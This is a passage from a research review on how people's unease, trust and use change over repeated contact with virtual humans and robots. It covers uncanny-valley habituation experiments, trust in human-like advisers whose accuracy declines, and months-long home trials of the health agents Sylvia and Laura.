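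Other findings suggest that repeated contact can instead deepen dislike. In a 1976 study of neighbours cited by Złotowski and colleagues, people who disliked someone at first disliked that person more as they had more contact. *Mere Exposure Effect on Uncanny Feelings toward Virtual Characters and Robots* (Corral, 2014) describes a 1976 experiment by Grush in which repetition made positive words seem more positive and negative words more negative. If people respond to agents in the same way, a user who finds a virtual human repellent in the first week may find it more repellent by the tenth.

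Experience could also make flawed faces more uncanny. According to *The deviation-from-familiarity effect*, expertise with a category makes its deviant members more uncanny. Someone who knows a kind of face well has a more exact idea of how it should look, so they notice more of what is wrong with it.

### Job interviews with a robot

Złotowski and colleagues recruited 60 Japanese students and analysed data from 58, because a software failure spoiled two records. Each student met one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 is an android copy of a real man and can pass for human for a few seconds. Robovie R2 has a head and hands but is plainly a machine. To make sure Geminoid fell into the uncanny valley, the researchers gave it a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements that did not suit an adult man. Robovie had the same voice and movements. A hidden operator controlled both robots.

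The students first watched a 15-second video in which the robot introduced itself. They then sat 1.5 metres from it and answered three neutral questions, such as where they had come from. In the second and third meetings, the robot interviewed them for a job, once for an engineering position and once for a bank manager position. They prepared from a fictional CV and expected extra pay if they got the job.

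The robot's manner in the interviews depended on the group. The friendly robot nodded, made sounds of agreement and hinted at the end that it approved of the answers. The unfriendly one shook its head or used a rather rude Japanese expression of indifference, and suggested that the applicant try elsewhere. After each meeting the students went behind a screen and rated the robot on a laptop. The whole procedure took about an hour.

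The table shows how eeriness ratings differed. Generalised eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with each factor.

| Factor | Average eeriness (1 to 5) | Generalised eta squared | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Geminoid 3.31, Robovie 3.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Manner | Unfriendly 3.30, friendly 3.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Repetition | First meeting 3.25, third meeting 3.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

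Both robots seemed less eerie with repeated meetings, and the researchers found no sign that eeriness fell faster for one than for the other. By the third meeting, Geminoid was about as eerie as Robovie had been after the first, but Robovie had become less eerie too, so Geminoid was still the eerier of the two.

The drop was small, though, with a standardised difference of about 0.25 when calculated from the published averages. The direct comparison of the first and third meetings was not significant (p = 0.08). The robot's manners mattered almost as much as its body, and both mattered far more than meeting it two more times. Manners may have mattered so much partly because a Japanese interviewer would rarely be so openly rude, which made the unfriendly robot strange as well as unpleasant.

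People came to like the friendly robots more than the unfriendly ones. Before the interviews began, the two groups liked their robots about equally. After the third meeting, the friendly robots scored 3.97 out of 5 for liking and the unfriendly ones 3.20. Most of this difference came from Robovie, which averaged 4.15 when friendly and 3.26 when unfriendly. For Geminoid, manner made no significant difference, and the published averages imply a gap of only about 0.3 points. Friendliness may not be enough to make people like an android they find creepy. But the evidence that manner mattered more for Robovie than for Geminoid was marginal (p = 0.07), and Geminoid's fixed, stern face may have undercut its friendly behaviour.

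Eeriness and liking were almost uncorrelated (−0.13), so users may get used to a strange face without becoming fond of it. The students also did not come to see the robots as more human. Their ratings of qualities such as warmth and sociability fell from 3.40 after the first meeting to 2.86 after the third, on a seven-point scale. Robovie scored higher on these qualities than Geminoid, the opposite of what one would expect from Gray and Wegner's theory.

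### The test of automatic reactions

People can change what they say about a robot without changing how they react to it, so the researchers also used a Brief Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. People who associate the robot with eeriness should sort faster when words for the robot and words for eeriness share a response key. The test showed no significant effect of the robot's body, its manner or repeated meetings.

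The test did not detect a difference between the android and the mechanical robot, so its result is weak evidence about whether automatic unease fades. The category label on the screen was "Interview Robot *Robo*", and students may have reacted to the idea of robots in general. The test also used "Human" as a contrasting category, so feelings about people could have affected the scores. In 2025, Yamaguchi avoided both problems in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces* by using photographs of 50 robot faces and no human category, and found the valley with two different timed tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the three meetings with these better tests.

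### Problems with the comparison

The students rated Geminoid as only slightly more human-like than Robovie (2.47 against 2.17 out of 5, p = 0.08). Geminoid's unsuitable voice and movements apparently made it seem less human as well as more eerie. Robovie also has a big, childlike head and a face that seems to smile, so the robots differed in more than human-likeness. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people get used to an odd robot than of whether human-likeness causes the oddness.

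The effect of repetition is also hard to isolate because the first meeting was small talk and the others were interviews. The students had already rated the robot after the video, but the published analysis starts after the first meeting, so it would not show any sharp drop in eeriness between first seeing the robot and first talking to it.

### Meetings a week apart

*I Can See It in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment in which 52 students in Sweden met Furhat three times, about a week apart. Furhat is a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask from inside, which makes it more similar to a virtual human than Geminoid is. Each student saw a human face, a mechanical one or a blend of the two. They chatted with Furhat for two minutes, played a geography game with it for ten, and chatted again.

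Discomfort fell from 2.02 to 1.64 on a seven-point scale, a standardised difference of about 0.6. Feelings of threat also fell, but liking did not reliably change. In the Złotowski experiment, too, unease faded but liking did not grow. Furhat remembered facts from earlier chats, which may have helped put people at ease.

However, discomfort was low from the start, and no face caused more of it than the others. The experiment shows that mild unease about a talking head wears off, but not what happens to strong unease about a near-human face. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eeriness and trust, describes an earlier study with the same limitation. 48 people rated Furhat at first sight, after an introduction and after a game, and found it mildly uncanny at most.

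Perugia and colleagues also tracked where people looked. Those who felt more discomfort looked at Furhat less while chatting, though gaze accounted for only about 5% of the differences in discomfort. In the first session, people looked at the robot 73% of the time in the opening chat and 58% in the closing one. By the third session, the figures were 69% and 68%, which suggests that people's behaviour was settling down too.

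Interacting with one robot does not seem to make people less averse to others. In *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley* (Strait, 2018), 71 students first did a simple task with a person or with a robot of low or moderate human-likeness. They then looked at pictures of many robots and people, and could press a key to remove any picture. They removed 66% of the highly human-like robots because they found them unnerving, compared with 37% of the least human-like robots and 13% of the people. Strait concluded that exposure does not reduce the aversion. But no one did the first task with a highly human-like robot, so the experiment does not show whether people get used to a particular android.

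### People who often see virtual characters

Most of the evidence on exposure to on-screen faces comes from comparing people with different habits. In *Using computer-generated faces in experimental psychology*, Di Natale, La Rocca and colleagues (2024) asked participants how often they came across realistic virtual characters, for example in video games. They compared 42 people who did so more than once a week with 55 who did so less than once a month or never. Everyone rated photographs of real faces and computer-generated copies at two levels of realism.

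The frequent viewers found the computer-generated faces less eerie than the other group did. On a seven-point scale, they rated the more realistic copies 4.05 and the less realistic ones 4.30, while the other group rated them 4.51 and 4.81. The difference between the groups was about half as large for real faces and was not significant. Both groups found the more realistic copies less eerie than the less realistic ones, which fits the uncanny slope better than the valley.

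These results are consistent with habituation, but people who find virtual characters creepy may also play fewer games. Di Natale and colleagues did not assign anyone to see more or fewer characters, so they can't separate the two explanations. The faces were also small still images without hair, so the results don't cover reactions to flaws in movement, such as a badly timed smile.

### A bodily response to odd-looking agents

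A University of Hamburg study suggests that asking people how they feel may miss part of their reaction. In *The uncanny valley effect and immune activation in virtual reality* (Diekhof, Kastner and colleagues, 2025), participants wore a headset and met ten agents at a virtual bus stop. They had to walk up to each agent and hold eye contact until it smiled, which took about 15 seconds. The researchers took saliva samples before and after, and tested them for an antibody that helps protect against respiratory infections.

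One group met cartoon agents. A second met realistic agents that went cross-eyed at close range, twisted their upper bodies awkwardly and smiled only with their mouths. A third met the same realistic agents after the researchers had corrected the eyes, posture and smile and added gestures such as waving. The second and third groups therefore saw agents that looked much the same but differed in their nonverbal behaviour.

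Among the 66 people in the analysis, the antibody rose from an average of 22.9 to 50.8 micrograms per millilitre in those who met the odd agents, and hardly changed in the other groups. The researchers interpret this as support for the threat-avoidance theory. In their view, the agents' flaws seemed to signal an infection, and the body prepared for it.

Yet the three groups did not differ in how uncanny they reported feeling during the session. They did notice the flaws, since participants overall rated the odd agents as eerier when they watched short videos of all three kinds of agent afterwards. The university's press release, *Uncanny virtual humans trigger immune response* (2025), omits these eeriness ratings and says that the questionnaires showed no major differences between the agents.

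If the antibody response is automatic, users could stop reporting unease while their bodies continue to react, but this is speculative. People who found the odd agents eerier did not show a larger rise in antibodies, so the response and the feeling may be largely unrelated. The group that met the odd agents also started with the lowest antibody level, so part of its rise could be a return to normal after a chance low reading. However, the same laboratory had already found a similar rise with the same agents during the COVID-19 pandemic. The new study gave each participant only one session, so it can't show whether the response weakens with repetition.

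### Current AI-generated faces and longer use

There is little evidence on the latest AI-generated faces, and little of it concerns faces that talk. In *Uncanny or Not?* (2025), a study of autism and the perception of AI-generated faces, only 3.5% of participants reported specific discomfort with AI-generated content. This suggests that such images no longer disturb many people, but the finding may not apply to moving agents, because the unease in the Hamburg study came largely from eyes, posture and smiles in motion.

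*Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, a 2026 experiment, tested a virtual doctor powered by a language model, which is closer to the agents people now use. Participants rated its human-like version as moderately eerie (3.14), but those who found it eerier did not rate it significantly lower for competence or presence. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 40 people, which is too small to detect a weak link. Participants also rated this version as not very human-like (2.87), so the experiment did not test the most realistic talking faces available.

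People use coaches and companions for months, but none of these experiments lasted that long. The three meetings with Geminoid took place within an hour, and those with Furhat within about two weeks. Both robots were also physically in the room, while a virtual human stays on a screen or in a headset, where a user can look away or close the app. Unease may well fade early with virtual humans too, since Furhat's face was itself computer graphics, but what happens later is unknown. If expertise makes deviations more disturbing, a user who has seen the same face every day for a year may react more strongly than a newcomer when it moves wrongly or when an update changes it.

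## Trust in a human-like adviser whose advice gets worse

People who are used to an agent's face still have to decide how much to rely on its advice. This is hardest when the agent has long been right and then starts making mistakes, for example after a software change. If people treat computers as they treat other people, they should react to these mistakes much as they would to a person's. Automation researchers have argued instead that people respond to machines differently from how they respond to other people.

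In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues proposed that human-likeness determines which of these theories applies. They ran three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, which the researchers called "trust resilience". The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain, and the differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person would.

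Uncertainty may matter because people who can check every answer don't need to judge the adviser by its looks, while those who can't have less to go on and may be more influenced by its face or manner.

### A replication and two smaller experiments

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the experiment with a vocabulary task in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, but the effect did not clearly reappear. For each of 96 foreign words, sixty people guessed the meaning alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and made a final decision. The ratings measured subjective trust, and switching to the recommended answer counted as behavioural trust.

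Each participant had four advisers: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each adviser's accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

The design may have hidden a real effect. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each adviser gave only six recommendations at each level of accuracy, so people had little time to notice a change before accuracy changed again. People also worked with all four advisers, and after watching one or two get worse, they may have expected the others to get worse too.

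Other experiments found effects in opposite directions. Vattheuer, Baecker and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Trust*, compared a voice-operated calculator kiosk with a humanoid version. People trusted the humanoid more overall, and its errors reduced their trust less. But in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (2016), a brain-imaging study, people came to use bad advice from a human less than bad advice from a machine. This difference appeared only in the second run of the task. The reported statistics imply that only 12 people had each kind of adviser, and the result was not far below the significance threshold (p = 0.035).

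### When slow loss of trust helps and when it harms

Suppose someone asks a virtual dietitian whether particular foods fit their diet, and would get 70% of these yes-or-no questions right without help. At first the agent is always right, and the person always follows its advice. Then a faulty update cuts its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

Say that the person goes on following 80% of the answers if the agent looks human, but soon follows only 20% if it is a plain text box. (These percentages are invented.) The person uses their own judgement for the rest. If they choose at random which answers to follow, the share of correct decisions is:

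share followed × agent's accuracy + share not followed × 0.7

This comes to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54 with the human-like agent and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 with the text box. This person makes 12 more mistakes in every 100 decisions by continuing to trust the agent.

The result reverses if the developer soon fixes the fault but the person's habits stay the same.

| | Follows 80% of answers | Follows 20% of answers |
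|---|---|---|
| Agent still right 50% of the time | 54% correct | 66% correct |
| Agent right 100% of the time again | 94% correct | 76% correct |

The person who lost trust quickly now makes 18 more mistakes per 100 decisions than the one who did not. A user who can't tell the agent's good spells from its bad ones should keep following it as long as its average accuracy is higher than their own. In this example, the agent's average is higher unless it is faulty more than 60% of the time.

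Resilient trust therefore helps users when a good adviser has a brief lapse, but it is dangerous when the decline lasts. The agent's face doesn't help the user tell which is happening. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) tested this with a system called SAM, shown to some participants as a realistic humanoid robot and to others as a camera eye. The researchers expected that people might rate the humanoid as more trustworthy but would be no better at judging when to use its advice. They found that meaningful communication helped people match their trust to the system's reliability, but a human-like appearance did not.

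People can trust bad advice even when the adviser has no realistic face. In the brain-imaging study, people with no adviser performed better than those advised by either a human or a machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports a more extreme case, in which participants made simulated life-or-death decisions and an AI agent then disagreed with them at random about half the time. They often changed their minds, even though the agent had introduced itself as fallible. One of the paper's two experiments used virtual robots on a screen. A more human-like social manner raised trust modestly, largely regardless of how human the robot looked.

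### Why a human-like adviser may have more to lose

The opposing prediction is that a human-like appearance may lead people to expect human abilities, so the same mistake disappoints them more. For example, according to Sun and Chen (2026), in *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?*, IKEA withdrew its virtual assistant Anna because users expected too much and took conversations beyond what its script could handle.

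A failure may also feel like a betrayal. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* argues that people hold an AI responsible for its actions if they think it can act for itself, and otherwise hold its designer responsible. On this account, the more an agent seems to make its own choices, the more a failure hurts.

The best-known evidence comes from customer service. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic and colleagues found that customers who were already angry when they contacted a company were less satisfied with a chatbot if it was more human-like. They also thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who were not angry did not react this way. The researchers argued that human-like cues raised expectations of what the chatbot could do, which it then failed to meet.

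In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction with a physical robot. De Visser, a co-author, has therefore helped produce evidence for both sides. Fifty men talked face to face with the humanoid robot Pepper while a hidden operator controlled it from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh" while listening to one group. With the other group, it spoke the same lines but stayed motionless. The groups therefore differed in Pepper's nonverbal behaviour, but not in its appearance or the content of its advice.

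In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three interactions with Pepper during one visit of about two and a half hours. After four minutes of casual conversation, he chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one of the others. He then ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical reasons and asked the man to repeat himself.

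Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. Reported trust fell sharply for both versions, but the loss of trust was linked to what the men then did only with the expressive robot. The men's levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, rose during the errors, and higher levels were correlated with lower trust in the expressive robot. The researchers conclude that expressive behaviour makes people more engaged but can make a robot's errors disproportionately damaging.

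George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* goes further and reports that trust declined faster with the expressive robot. The trust questionnaires can't show this because the men filled them in only after each interaction and all the errors came in the last one. The two groups also may not have experienced the same offence, since a robot that nods attentively and then interrupts might seem ruder than one that interrupts without moving.

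The hormone result is the least secure finding. The chain from brain activity through oxytocin to lost influence comes from exploratory analyses, and checks that varied the order of the interactions supported it only weakly. Ayaz, de Visser and Krueger also point out that all the participants were young men and that the study used one robot design.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement these studies seem to show arises because they examined different kinds of failure. De Visser and colleagues studied advice that slowly became less accurate, and found that human-likeness protected trust more when people were uncertain. A customer who still has no refund after contacting the company about it doesn't have that uncertainty. Pepper's mistakes were also easy to notice, and they broke the rules of polite conversation as well as making its advice worse. When an agent is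 designed to be treated as a social partner, bad manners may well reduce trust more than a wrong answer about vocabulary.

The studies also measure different outcomes. *Blame the Bot* measured satisfaction and opinions of the company, but people can be annoyed with an adviser and still follow its advice. Even researchers who measure trust can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. If trust in a human-like agent falls from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale, while trust in a plain one falls from 5 to 3.5, the human-like agent has lost more trust, yet people still trust it more. Researchers would call trust in the human-like agent fragile if they compared the declines, but resilient if they compared the final scores.

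Expectations can also depend on an agent's role. In *Low-rank human-like agents*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people play a simple air-traffic control game with artificial teammates of different military ranks. Participants trusted low-ranked human-like teammates more and blamed them less. Perhaps people expect less of a junior colleague, so a failure surprises them less. If so, designers could make a lifelike agent's failures less damaging to trust by presenting it as an assistant or trainee rather than an expert.

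These differences do not fully explain the conflicting results. The vocabulary experiment had a design close to the original's but found little sign of resilience, and the brain-imaging study found that a human adviser lost influence sooner than a machine. Trust resilience is a plausible effect of human-likeness, but the evidence is too inconsistent for designers to count on it. Studies of robot or human advisers are also only indirect evidence of how users would treat a virtual human.

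### Apologies and explanations

People repair trust by admitting a mistake, apologising or showing that they meant well. The original experiments suggest that how an agent behaves after an error may matter more than its appearance. Human-like repair behaviour largely removed the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human.

How an agent explains its mistake also matters. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people play a simulated military mission with either a virtual human or a robot partner, which led the way and was supposed to warn of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite knowing the risk.

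The first explanation restored the partner's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only its perceived ability. This makes sense, because a partner that accepts a risk on someone else's behalf may be competent without having that person's interests at heart. The results did not differ between the virtual human and the robot, so this experiment provides no evidence that a human appearance makes an explanation more convincing.

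*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026) tested polite and impolite robots that did not look human, and people trusted them least when they behaved incorrectly. A sincere-sounding apology can even do harm. If it persuaded the user of the faulty dietitian to start following its advice again before anyone had fixed the fault, the user would make more mistakes. The agent would be more useful if it told the user which kinds of answer had become unreliable.

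It is also unclear how well an apology works after months of use. The people who tired of Laura, the exercise coach, complained that identical encouragement began to sound insincere, and identical apologies probably would too.

### Trust in ability and trust from closeness

Researchers often divide trust into cognitive trust, which is a judgement about an agent's ability and reliability, and affective trust, which comes from warmth and an emotional bond. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) uses the same division for AI that gives advice. Bad advice should damage cognitive trust directly, but its effect on affective trust is harder to predict.

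Ning's (2025) master's thesis from Delft, *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots*, tracked both cognitive and affective trust. People talked to a social robot called Navel in three rounds of a card-reading task and answered questions about trust after each one. Cognitive trust stayed stable, while affective trust gradually rose. People trusted a more social version of the robot more, but the thesis found no significant evidence that trust in it developed differently over the rounds.

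Cognitive trust hardly changed, perhaps because a card reading has no right answer and so gave people little chance to judge Navel's competence. They would get more evidence from a dietitian or an exercise coach. But if affective trust grows with use, someone might stay with an adviser out of fondness even after noticing that its advice has got worse. None of these experiments tests that, because none lets a bond develop for weeks before the advice gets worse.

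Ning's study comes closest to following a user over time. Topoglu and colleagues measured trust repeatedly, but only within one visit. The experiments with declining advice tracked changes from one recommendation to the next, which is very different from watching a familiar adviser get worse over a month.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a review, describes a study of people who already used a virtual personal assistant. Those who saw their assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more. This may mean that human-likeness builds trust, or that people come to see an assistant they trust as more human. The experiments in the review, which varied human-like features, had mixed results.

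A Purdue University team found that people trusted a virtual agent more, liked it more and thought it more knowledgeable if it looked and sounded like someone they knew. The familiar and unfamiliar agents gave exactly the same information, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*. This familiarity is different from getting to know an agent through months of use, but it shows how a lifelike agent could gain trust unrelated to its accuracy, for example if a company gave an adviser the face and voice of a user's relative.

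More natural conversation does not build trust with everyone, either. Sun and Chen showed people videos of virtual agents that gave either scripted or natural replies. People who were temporarily lonely because of their circumstances were more willing to use the agent with natural replies, partly because they felt more affective trust in it. Chronically lonely people tended to prefer the scripted one. Sun and Chen think natural conversation can make chronically lonely people want to withdraw, as they might from a person. But the participants were reacting to imagined customer-service situations, and people might become more comfortable with a natural-sounding agent as they got to know it.

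Experience with AI may change what people expect of a virtual human. In *Rapid Judgment in the Age of AI*, Mozgai, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) showed 354 American adults a ten-second video of a virtual human for people who care for a relative or friend. Among those who had never used AI tools, 21% raised concerns about what the agent could do or whether they could use it, compared with 10% of those who had. Discomfort with the agent's human-like form was more common among people who had used AI tools (17.1%) than among those who hadn't (8.5%), though this difference narrowly missed significance. The researchers suggest that experience makes people's criticisms more specific. However, the study compared different people at a single point in time, and those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in age, education and other ways.

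## Virtual humans in the homes of patients and older people

Health researchers have put agents into people's homes for months, though with few participants. *An Embodied Conversational Agent in an eHealth Self-management Intervention* (ter Stal, Sloots and colleagues, 2021), a study from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, followed 11 patients who had an agent called Sylvia on a tablet for about four months. Their median age was 70, and all of them had both chronic heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that gets worse over time.

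### Sylvia, a cartoon coach for lung and heart patients

Sylvia was a cartoon woman in a T-shirt who stayed in the bottom right-hand corner of the app. The designers gave her a backstory in which she lived in the Twente region and had mild asthma, hoping that patients would identify with her. She blinked every ten seconds and moved her mouth when a new sentence appeared, but she had no voice. Patients read her lines and chose an answer. She looked and moved much less like a person than a modern virtual human does, so the results reflect her conversation more than her appearance or nonverbal behaviour.

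Sylvia reminded patients of unfinished tasks, commented on how they used their inhalers, gave health tips and made small talk. Treatment decisions came from a separate system, which read the patients' daily symptom diaries and told them, for example, when to start a course of medication or phone a nurse.

The agent, Sylvia, was one part of a much larger programme. *Adherence to an eHealth Self-Management Intervention*, by Sloots, Bakker and colleagues, describes two group training sessions, an individual session and a follow-up call, all with specialist nurses. A nurse also checked each patient's health online every week. No group had the same programme without Sylvia, so the researchers could not tell whether she added anything.

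Thirteen patients agreed to take part. One died before the start and another withdrew after the first training session. Few dropped out after that, but most of the selection had already happened. At one of the two hospitals, 50 patients met the criteria and only 10 ended up in the study. Those 10 probably included few people who dislike the idea of a health coach on a tablet.

### First impressions and later ratings

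The patients first rated Sylvia from a picture, before they knew the app contained an agent. They rated her again after three and nine weeks. The table gives their median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | From a picture | After 3 weeks | After 9 weeks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| Expertise | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.47 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
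| Authority | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| Involvement | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.68 |
| Likelihood of following her advice | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.01 |

The data are too thin to support the researchers' conclusion that the first impression of an agent seems to last. Only eight or nine people answered each question all three times. The median for trustworthiness rose by two points and then fell back, but the differences were not close to statistically significant. A test with so few people would detect only a large change that most patients shared. Friendliness may have stayed the same, but the other ratings could have moved in either direction.

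The fall in willingness to follow advice is better evidence, because it was large enough to show up even in a sample of nine. It happened within three weeks, and the partial recovery by week nine was not significant. But when patients first said they would probably listen to a coach like Sylvia, they had not yet experienced her advice.

The interviews suggest what went wrong. Sylvia recommended physical activity to a patient who had just reported symptoms. As soon as patients opened the app, she asked whether they had followed an instruction they had not yet seen. Some of her comments on inhaler use were wrong, and many patients complained about faulty sensors. Ter Stal and colleagues think patients had expected more than the agent could do. Seven of the nine people interviewed saw no value in her, and one called her "extremely annoying". Another patient liked her informal manner and said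 she could make someone laugh on a bad day.

Patients also blamed Sylvia for things she had not done. One man said he would check with a doctor before taking prednisolone, a steroid, on her advice, but the advice came from the decision system, not from her. Another distrusted her because he wrongly thought her messages relied on an inaccurate step counter. Users may well judge a whole system by its agent when the agent is the only part with a face.

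The patients' behavior was less negative than their comments. They completed 91% of their symptom diaries on the right day, according to Sloots and colleagues, so people can dislike an agent and still use the product it belongs to. Sylvia's reminders may have helped, but so may knowing that a nurse would look at the diary. Patients took only 11 of the 24 actions the decision system recommended. Some had good reasons, such as already being in hospital. The recommendation they most often ignored was to phone the nurse, usually about dizziness.

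Ter Stal and colleagues also write that their study showed a photorealistic agent could make people more likely to follow advice, but they did not test such an agent. One patient wanted a photorealistic nurse, and another suggested a white coat and a stethoscope. A third said he listened to people and not to devices, and better graphics would not address that objection.

### Small talk that most patients ignored

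The designers wrote Sylvia's small talk as a seven-episode soap opera about her home, husband, child, neighbour, hobbies and dog. Patients who finished an episode could start the next one the following day. Seven of the 11 patients never finished the first episode. Five of those interviewed said the stories did not interest them, though two of the five thought lonely people might like them.

One patient finished all seven episodes, then returned to Sylvia 45 times, each time getting a message that she had nothing more to say. The researchers do not report why. Most patients wanted less of Sylvia, so an average would misrepresent both them and this patient, who apparently wanted more. Ter Stal and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of small talk to how much each person uses.

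Older people in Boston responded very differently to the small talk of Laura, the exercise coach from the FitTrack trial. In *It's just like you talk to a friend*, Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues installed Laura in the homes of 10 people for two months in 2003, on a computer with a large touch screen. Another 11 people got a pedometer and leaflets about walking. Participants averaged 74 years old, and two-thirds had used a computer a few times at most. Several of those with Laura enjoyed the small talk and wanted more of it.

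The two groups of users differed in health, country and much else, so any explanation is a guess. One plausible reason is that Laura mostly asked users about themselves, for example where they came from or how they liked living in Boston, whereas Sylvia told stories about herself. Laura also spoke aloud and made small talk before discussing the day's walking, while Sylvia's stories had little to do with why the patients had opened the app.

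In both studies, however, an agent lost credibility by ignoring or misreading a person's health. One woman said that Laura did not understand her condition and kept telling her to walk 10,000 steps, which she could not do. Participants often mistyped their step counts, and for two of them these errors led Laura to set unrealistic goals.

### Two months with Laura

People with Laura increased their walking by about 411 steps a day each week, compared with 84 in the group with leaflets. Over eight weeks, that adds up to a difference of about 2,600 steps a day. But Laura's group also had daily goals, progress charts and feedback, which the leaflet group did not, so the gain may have had little to do with Laura as a character. An active control would have separated the two explanations by giving a comparison group the same help and attention, including the goals and charts, without the animated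 woman.

At the end of the two months, participants rated their trust in Laura at an average of 6.4 out of 7 and their liking for her at 6.3. They rated the relationship 6.8 on a scale from "stranger" to "close friend". These ratings are far warmer than Sylvia's, but the researchers collected them only once, so they do not show whether trust grew. Participants may also have been more polite because they gave the ratings while a member of the research team was at their home to collect the computer.

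In interviews, people said Laura seemed strange at first and became familiar after three or four evenings, a change that the ratings could not capture. One woman began to feel bad about Laura being "stuck in that box". Eight of the 10 placed her somewhere between a computer and a person.

Even so, people typically talked to Laura every day in the first week but once or twice a week by the end. One participant never switched the computer on after the first visit, although she said she had. Four of the 21 people withdrew, two from each group, because of their own or a relative's health. As in the FitTrack trial, people said they wanted to continue (6.4 out of 7 here) but did not use the system steadily.

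Bickmore and colleagues had hoped that Laura would also make people less lonely. Life satisfaction did not change in either group, and loneliness fell significantly only in the group given leaflets. The groups did not differ significantly at the end, so this is not evidence that Laura kept anyone lonely. The researchers suggest that walking may have brought the leaflet group into contact with other people, but this would not explain why Laura's group, who walked more, had no significant drop in loneliness. Only 29% of participants lived alone, which left limited room for improvement.

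The interviews gave no sign that Laura replaced participants' contact with other people. One woman talked to Laura while her granddaughter watched. Another showed Laura to a friend, who then kept asking whether she had talked to Laura the night before.

### Loneliness and depression before and after

The largest summary of this research, *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Nine used robots, four used voice assistants such as Amazon's Echo, two used chatbots and two used embodied agents on a screen. Only one study used a large language model. The shortest study consisted of three brief sessions and the longest lasted four months.

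Too few studies had usable comparison groups, so the researchers pooled the changes among people who had an agent. They divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. The same rough thresholds for small and large effects apply, although this calculation differs from the standardised difference between two groups.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
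|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 10 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| Depression | 9 | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.60 |

Only one study, which tested a chatbot, measured anxiety, and it found no significant change (0.23). None of the studies used a validated measure of social isolation, which is how little contact people have rather than how lonely they feel. The meta-analysis therefore cannot show whether agents displace human company.

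Changes like these can occur without an agent. People tend to join a loneliness study when they feel unusually lonely, and many would feel better a month later anyway, a pattern called regression to the mean. Visits from friendly researchers may also help. In the Boston trial, people who had leaflets and no agent became less lonely by roughly 0.9 (calculated from the published test) on the scale used in the meta-analysis. That is close to the best result in any of the pooled studies (0.96).

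The improvement in depression was also modest in practical terms. Scores on a 15-point questionnaire for older people fell by an average of 1.3 points, but one person's score needs to change by about 1.95 points to be distinguishable from measurement error. Satake and colleagues rated just one of the 17 studies as high quality, and none kept assessors unaware of which treatment people had received. The few controlled trials showed small differences between groups.

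An earlier meta-analysis, *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Ma and colleagues, 2020), pooled randomised trials in which the control group had no virtual human. The average benefit was 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.29. The outcomes ranged from physical activity to knowledge about medication, so this figure cannot be compared directly with those for loneliness. It suggests that virtual humans help a little on average, though in most of these trials people used them only once. Of the 34 articles on virtual humans used for treatment or advice without extra sensors, 27 relied on the same core software for speech and gesture, so the evidence comes largely from one family of agents.

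### Whether a physical robot helps more

Satake and colleagues also compared types of agent and found that loneliness improved by 0.48 in the four robot studies and by 0.27 in the six studies of other agents. They suggest, as an idea for future research, that a robot's gaze and movement may make it feel more like company.

The difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for robots (0.02 to 0.94) contains the whole interval for the other agents (0.17 to 0.37), and a test calculated from these intervals gives a p-value of about 0.4. The robots also did different things from the other agents, such as singing, playing games or giving reminders, and some of the people using them lived in care homes.

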